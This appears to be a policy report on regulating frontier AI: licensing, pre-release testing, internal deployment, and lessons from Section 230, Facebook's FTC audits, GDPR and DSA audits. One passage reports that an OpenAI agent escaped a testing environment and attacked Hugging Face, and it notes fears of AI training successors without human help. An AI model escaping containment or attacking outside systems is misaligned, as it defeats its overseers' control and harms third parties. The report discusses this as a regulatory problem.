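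How much a licence requirement would protect large companies from competition depends on the compute threshold at which it applies. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars. A $5 million licence would irritate a company that can spend that much, but would rarely keep it out of the market. If the threshold were a hundred times lower, the same licence could cost more than the training, and start-ups would have good reason to complain. Delays in granting licences might still favour the largest companies at any threshold, because they have income from existing products while they wait.

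A more serious objection is that officials would have to conclude that a model is safe enough before licensing it, and current tests are bad at establishing this. Officials would have to rely on their own judgement, which leaves room for favouritism. A president who disliked a company could have its licence delayed without giving a reason. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in June makes this a real concern. Supporters of licensing can reply that the government already has this kind of power and uses it without published criteria, so a statute with deadlines and appeals would be an improvement.

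Some people would rather rely on companies' promises. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says the companies' voluntary commitments with the White House are in many ways a positive step but leave questions unanswered. Voluntary standards are quicker to update when the technology changes. But they are least reliable when a company is losing to a rival and needs to release something soon, which is also when a release standard matters most.

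Compulsory testing with a power to block seems easier to defend for now than a full licence. To block a release, officials would have to point to a specific danger that testers had found, and current tests are reasonably good at finding dangers. The developer should have to wait for the tests to finish, because otherwise an underfunded agency would let models through by missing its deadlines. If researchers learn how to establish that a model is safe, the case for a licence will become much stronger.

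### Models that stay inside the company

A release standard doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a testing environment, and no customer was involved. Developers also use their models to build the next ones, and might do so for months before releasing anything. In November 2026, Hashim and colleagues described evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI was speeding up the companies' research. This evidence has increased fears that AI might soon train more powerful successors without human help.

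Strict release rules could even make the problem worse. A developer that needed approval to sell a model but not to use it internally would have more reason to keep its best model for its own use.

SB 53 regulates the internal use of models lightly, requiring large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of how they have assessed the catastrophic risks from it. The SAFE AI Act draft would go much further by requiring tests before internal deployment as well as before release. It would also let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

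Defining when internal use begins is hard because a developer produces many versions of a model during training, and its researchers start trying them out long before the last one is finished. Nobody could test every version in full. A more practical trigger for testing would be when the company lets a model change the company's code, reach the internet or work for long periods without supervision. A regulator would still have to find out that this had happened. Government evaluators working inside the company, as the SAFE draft proposes, would at least have a chance of knowing that the model existed.

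## How does this differ from earlier regulation of technology firms?

Testing models before release, or putting government evaluators inside a company, would depart from how governments have usually treated technology firms. Internet companies could launch a service without asking permission, and officials dealt with the harms later, if at all. Outside audits have more precedent. The United States has required them of Facebook since 2012 and the European Union has required them of the largest online platforms since 2023, with disappointing results in both cases.

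| | When the state acted | Who set the terms | Who checks compliance | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | Early, to protect online services | Congress limited liability, and platforms wrote their own rules | The platforms | Usually nothing, if a user wrote the harmful content |
| FTC orders on Facebook (US, 2012 and 2019) | After the alleged deception | The FTC and Facebook, in settlements | An outside assessor | Penalties and a stricter order |
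| General Data Protection Regulation (EU, 2018) | Long after companies began collecting data online | EU legislators, after years of lobbying | Companies, then national regulators | Fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Services Act (EU, 2023) | After a few platforms had become dominant | EU legislators, with much detail left to platforms | Auditors whom the platforms hire, then regulators | Fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |
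| AI laws and proposals | Before the worst feared harms | Legislators, though developers often write their own safety plans | Developers, outside auditors or government testers | Fines and, in some cases, an order to withhold a model |

### Immunity for online platforms

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post because it removed some posts and so acted like a publisher. A service that removed nothing was safer. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden thought the ruling punished companies for trying to keep their sites decent, and wrote Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in February 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write, with exceptions such as federal crimes and intellectual property. It also protects services that remove material in good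 faith.

Partly because of this immunity, social media became a "mostly self-policing industry", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* (2019). Platforms wrote their own rules on harassment and could change them whenever they liked. If a platform ignored its own rules, someone harmed by a post usually couldn't sue the platform.

In *Section 230*, Cox defends the law by arguing that any service displaying users' content would otherwise face open-ended liability. This is a good argument for services hosting millions of posts that nobody could check in advance, but it is weaker when a platform's own software selects which posts to promote, a practice few people had in mind in 1996.

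AI developers probably start without this protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that companies remain responsible for information they have developed themselves, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Cox and Wyden have both said they did not mean the law to cover generative AI. If courts agree, AI developers will face a risk of lawsuits that social media companies mostly escaped, even if Congress never passes an AI law.

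### What Facebook's assessors missed

In November 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The FTC took public comments on the settlement and made the order final in August 2012. Facebook had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine the programme every two years for 20 years. The United States had no general privacy law, so the FTC negotiated the detailed terms with Facebook alone.

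Facebook hired PwC to assess its privacy controls, and PwC found that from February 2015 to February 2017 they were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to the redacted copy of the assessment that EPIC (2018) obtained. By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had acquired data on as many as 87 million Facebook users.

Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reports that a quiz app collected the data sold to Cambridge Analytica in 2014, when Facebook still allowed such collection, and that Facebook learned of the sale in late 2015, well within the period PwC assessed. AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) reports that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC. But *The Guardian* had published a story about the data in December 2015, so PwC could have learned of it from public reporting.

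PwC may have done what the order asked and still missed the problem. It tested whether Facebook's controls were working. But Facebook's rules had let the app take the data, and the app's developer then passed the data on outside Facebook's systems. Checking a company against its own rules won't reveal that the rules are too loose. The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers have the same weakness.

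The FTC had doubts about the assessments before the scandal. In emails released to EPIC (2018), its staff complained that PwC's 2015 report did not show whether Facebook had addressed how its acquisitions affected privacy. They raised similar concerns in 2017, but the FTC reopened its investigation only in March 2018, after newspapers had made the affair a scandal.

In 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook had agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. The penalty was a record, but it equaled only about a month of the company's revenue. The majority statement, FTC (2019), said that Facebook had let financial considerations affect how it enforced its rules against outside users of its data. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and Mark Zuckerberg now has to certify compliance personally, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

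The new order requires assessors to gather facts and run tests themselves instead of relying mainly on what managers tell them, and it lets the FTC approve or remove them (FTC (2019)). These changes seem to have helped. In May 2023, when the FTC accused the company of breaking the new order, it cited gaps that the assessor had found in the privacy programme.

### Nine years of data protection politics

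European countries had general data protection laws long before Facebook existed, under an EU directive of 1995. The European Commission began consulting on a replacement in 2009, consulted again in 2010 and proposed the GDPR in January 2012. Legislators adopted it in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018.

Companies used the time to lobby. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. In 2013 a website called LobbyPlag showed that some of them matched documents from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, in places word for word. The US government lobbied too. Before publishing its proposal, the Commission dropped a clause restricting the transfer of Europeans' data to foreign authorities.

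In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, revealed how much data American agencies were collecting. The Parliament then put a version of the clause back, and the final law still has one. Legislators also raised the maximum fine to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, between the 2 per cent the Commission had proposed and the 5 per cent the Parliament wanted. The lobbyists changed a lot of wording but did not get a weak law, and they might well have done better without Snowden. A long process gives journalists and whistleblowers more time to embarrass companies, as well as giving companies more time to lobby.

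The GDPR relies heavily on companies to check themselves. They must keep records and carry out data protection impact assessments for risky projects, but they don't need a yearly independent audit. National regulators investigate, and Ireland's takes the lead for most big American companies because their European headquarters are there. The process can be very slow. In May 2023 Ireland fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, in a dispute that began with a complaint in 2013.

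The same law can work quickly against a new product. Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about a month while it made changes. The regulator did not need an AI law to act, and none had been used against ChatGPT anywhere by then.

### The audits of the largest platforms

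The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for the AI proposals, since it combines written risk assessments with independent audits. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. Every year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and children. They must also reduce those risks and pay for an outside audit (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission enforces the rules.

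The platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of the 19, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Tech Policy Press reported that many of these firms already did business with the platforms. Every platform except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion.

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports KPMG's tally of the audit opinions on each duty. Between the first and second years, positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The rest were positive with comments. These three shares add up to 100 per cent in both years, so they apparently leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. The negative share could therefore fall without any platform improving, if auditors gave no opinion on duties they had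 previously judged negative.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the central duties to assess and reduce risks. It found, for example, that X had not properly examined how its recommendation software affected those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations because the Commission was already investigating the company. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on any duty under investigation.

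BDO followed the advice of an accounting industry group, which argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that audit firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal justification for skipping provisions under investigation, and notes that EY skipped 14 in its audit of Facebook. The effect is perverse because an investigation is a sign that a duty needs more scrutiny, not less.

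Even where auditors gave an opinion, they often avoided deciding what the law meant. EY agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the Act, and used Meta's definitions of vague terms. The Act bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four of the first audits and found that Meta's auditors accepted the age a user had stated. Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors, but a 13-year-old who claimed to be 18 would have counted as an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its method for telling children from adults, but published no accuracy figures. The auditors gave both companies positive conclusions.

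TikTok's auditors admitted they lacked the evidence to tell whether changing a setting had altered recommendations throughout the year, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. An auditor who wants to keep a client could conclude from this that it is better not to admit such gaps in the evidence.

EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated in several reports that they expressed no opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or operated. Holznagel reads this as giving up, which is harsh but understandable, since the algorithms are a large part of what people worry about. Solarova and colleagues would rather have auditors create accounts that imitate users of known ages and compare what the platform shows them. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, recommend sampling posts before moderators have removed anything, to learn what people are trying to post, and again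 afterward, to learn what users see.

In November 2024 a Commission official called the first round of audits largely a success and said that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). The audit reports also disclosed some useful details. For example, Facebook considers a user to be "frequently" posting illegal content once they reach seven violations in a year, and then blocks their content in the relevant area for 24 hours.

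### Better risk assessments, after a fine

Critics were also dissatisfied with the platforms' own risk assessments. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found that the platforms' treatment of elections had not developed substantively between their first and second sets of published reports. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026), which reviewed three rounds of assessments, concluded that they were unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form.

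The Commission has started to punish bad assessments. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million because Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about e-commerce instead of evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Five months later it accepted Temu's plan to analyse its own risks and measure whether its precautions work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Most of the auditors achieved less than the Commission, which could judge the quality of an assessment and obtained a promise of a better one.

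Written standards may be helping too. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and most companies now compare themselves with these, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, and its auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But the guidelines may not explain that rating, since FTI had been tough on X without any such guidelines.

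Britain appoints outside experts differently. Under its Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can commission a "skilled person's report" on a platform or have the platform commission one with Ofcom's approval (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). X would have found it harder to replace a critic under that system.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law written for social media. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, will need yearly risk assessments and independent audits. The DSA will be stricter in this respect than the AI Act, which does not require a yearly independent audit of OpenAI's models.

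### Are governments acting earlier this time?

Several American officials have said that the government should act sooner on AI than it did on earlier internet companies. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the risks became real. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, made a similar argument that month about the previous generation of internet companies. Senator Schiff repeated the point in 2026.

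One way to test the claim is to count from the day the general public could use the product.

| Product | Binding rule | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (September 2006) | FTC order, on Facebook alone (August 2012) | Almost 6 years |
| Facebook | GDPR (May 2018) | Almost 12 years |
| Facebook | Digital Services Act duties (August 2023) | Almost 17 years |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | China's measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Under 9 months |
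| ChatGPT | EU duties on general-purpose models (August 2025) | 2 years 8 months |
| ChatGPT | California's SB 53 (January 2026) | 3 years 1 month |
| ChatGPT | US federal law on frontier models | None after 4 years |

The claim is true of China, the EU and a few American states, but not of Congress, where Blumenthal and Schiff serve. The table also somewhat overstates how much faster the AI laws came, because Facebook was subject to Europe's older data protection rules from the start, and language models existed before ChatGPT.

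Regret about social media can't be the whole explanation either, because the EU based much of its AI Act on product safety law and China already controlled online speech. In the US, Congress passed Section 230 eight years before Facebook existed, but failed to revisit it once a few platforms had become enormous.

Without a federal law, American presidents have relied on promises from companies. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, help people recognise AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The promises carried no penalties and were meant to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. No such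 federal regulations have.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public disclosures to score the 16 companies that eventually signed the commitments. The average score was 53 per cent overall, but only 17 per cent for protecting model weights. These scores measure disclosure better than conduct, since a company might protect its weights well and have good reason not to publish how. Without outside checks, the public cannot tell whether such a company is keeping its promise. The 2026 Accord improves on this by adding outside auditors, although participation is still voluntary.

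Federal policy on AI therefore looks more like the self-regulation of the 1990s than the speeches suggest. The exception is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline over a weekend, which no official ever did to Facebook.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments find it hard to choose when to regulate a new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easy to change while few people depend on it, but at that stage nobody knows which harms will matter. By the time the harms are obvious, many people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

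Social media became harder to regulate as the evidence for regulating it grew. In 2006 Facebook could easily have adopted a different way of making money, but legislators had little evidence that it should. By 2018 there was plenty of evidence, but Facebook had more than two billion users and an advertising business that depended on their data. An open-weight model can become hard to regulate much sooner, on the day the developer publishes the weights.

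Collingridge's advice was to make choices that are easy to reverse and to find mistakes quickly, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Some AI rules fit this advice. The EU can adjust its computation threshold, and the Great American AI Act would have expired after three years. Section 230 shows that a law can otherwise become as hard to change as a technology. Both Biden and Trump have called for its repeal, yet Congress has made only one significant cut to it in 30 years, for sex trafficking in 2018.

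### Does it help to ask early?

One argument for early consultation is that a developer can start keeping test records at little cost, but cannot recreate records it never made. Early consultation can also produce the standards that auditors need. The first platform auditors had no agreed standard for a good risk assessment, so they relied on the platforms' own definitions. Companies also have less to defend before a business model has settled. By the time Europe was debating the GDPR, whole industries depended on the practices it restricted.

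One argument against early consultations is that they favour whoever already knows the most, usually the developers. People whom a technology will harm in five years' time, such as rejected job applicants, don't know it yet, so they don't respond. Artists did write to NTIA in large numbers in 2023, but they could already see what was happening to their work.

Early rules also involve guesswork. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, left out general-purpose models. Even the winners from a rule are hard to predict. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that a week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook lost less business than their smaller rivals. The overall effect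 faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising. Big technology companies had lobbied hard against parts of the GDPR, so a company's opposition is poor evidence that a rule will hurt it.

These objections count more against settling the details early than against consulting early. A duty to report serious incidents is useful whichever harms turn up, while a numerical limit on what a model may do is useful only if regulators guessed the right harm. A government can also begin with a general duty and consult again when it knows more. The EU did this for children on social media, adopting a broad duty in 2022 and issuing detailed guidelines in 2025. The drawback is that for most of the time in between, the platforms largely decided for themselves what the duty meant.
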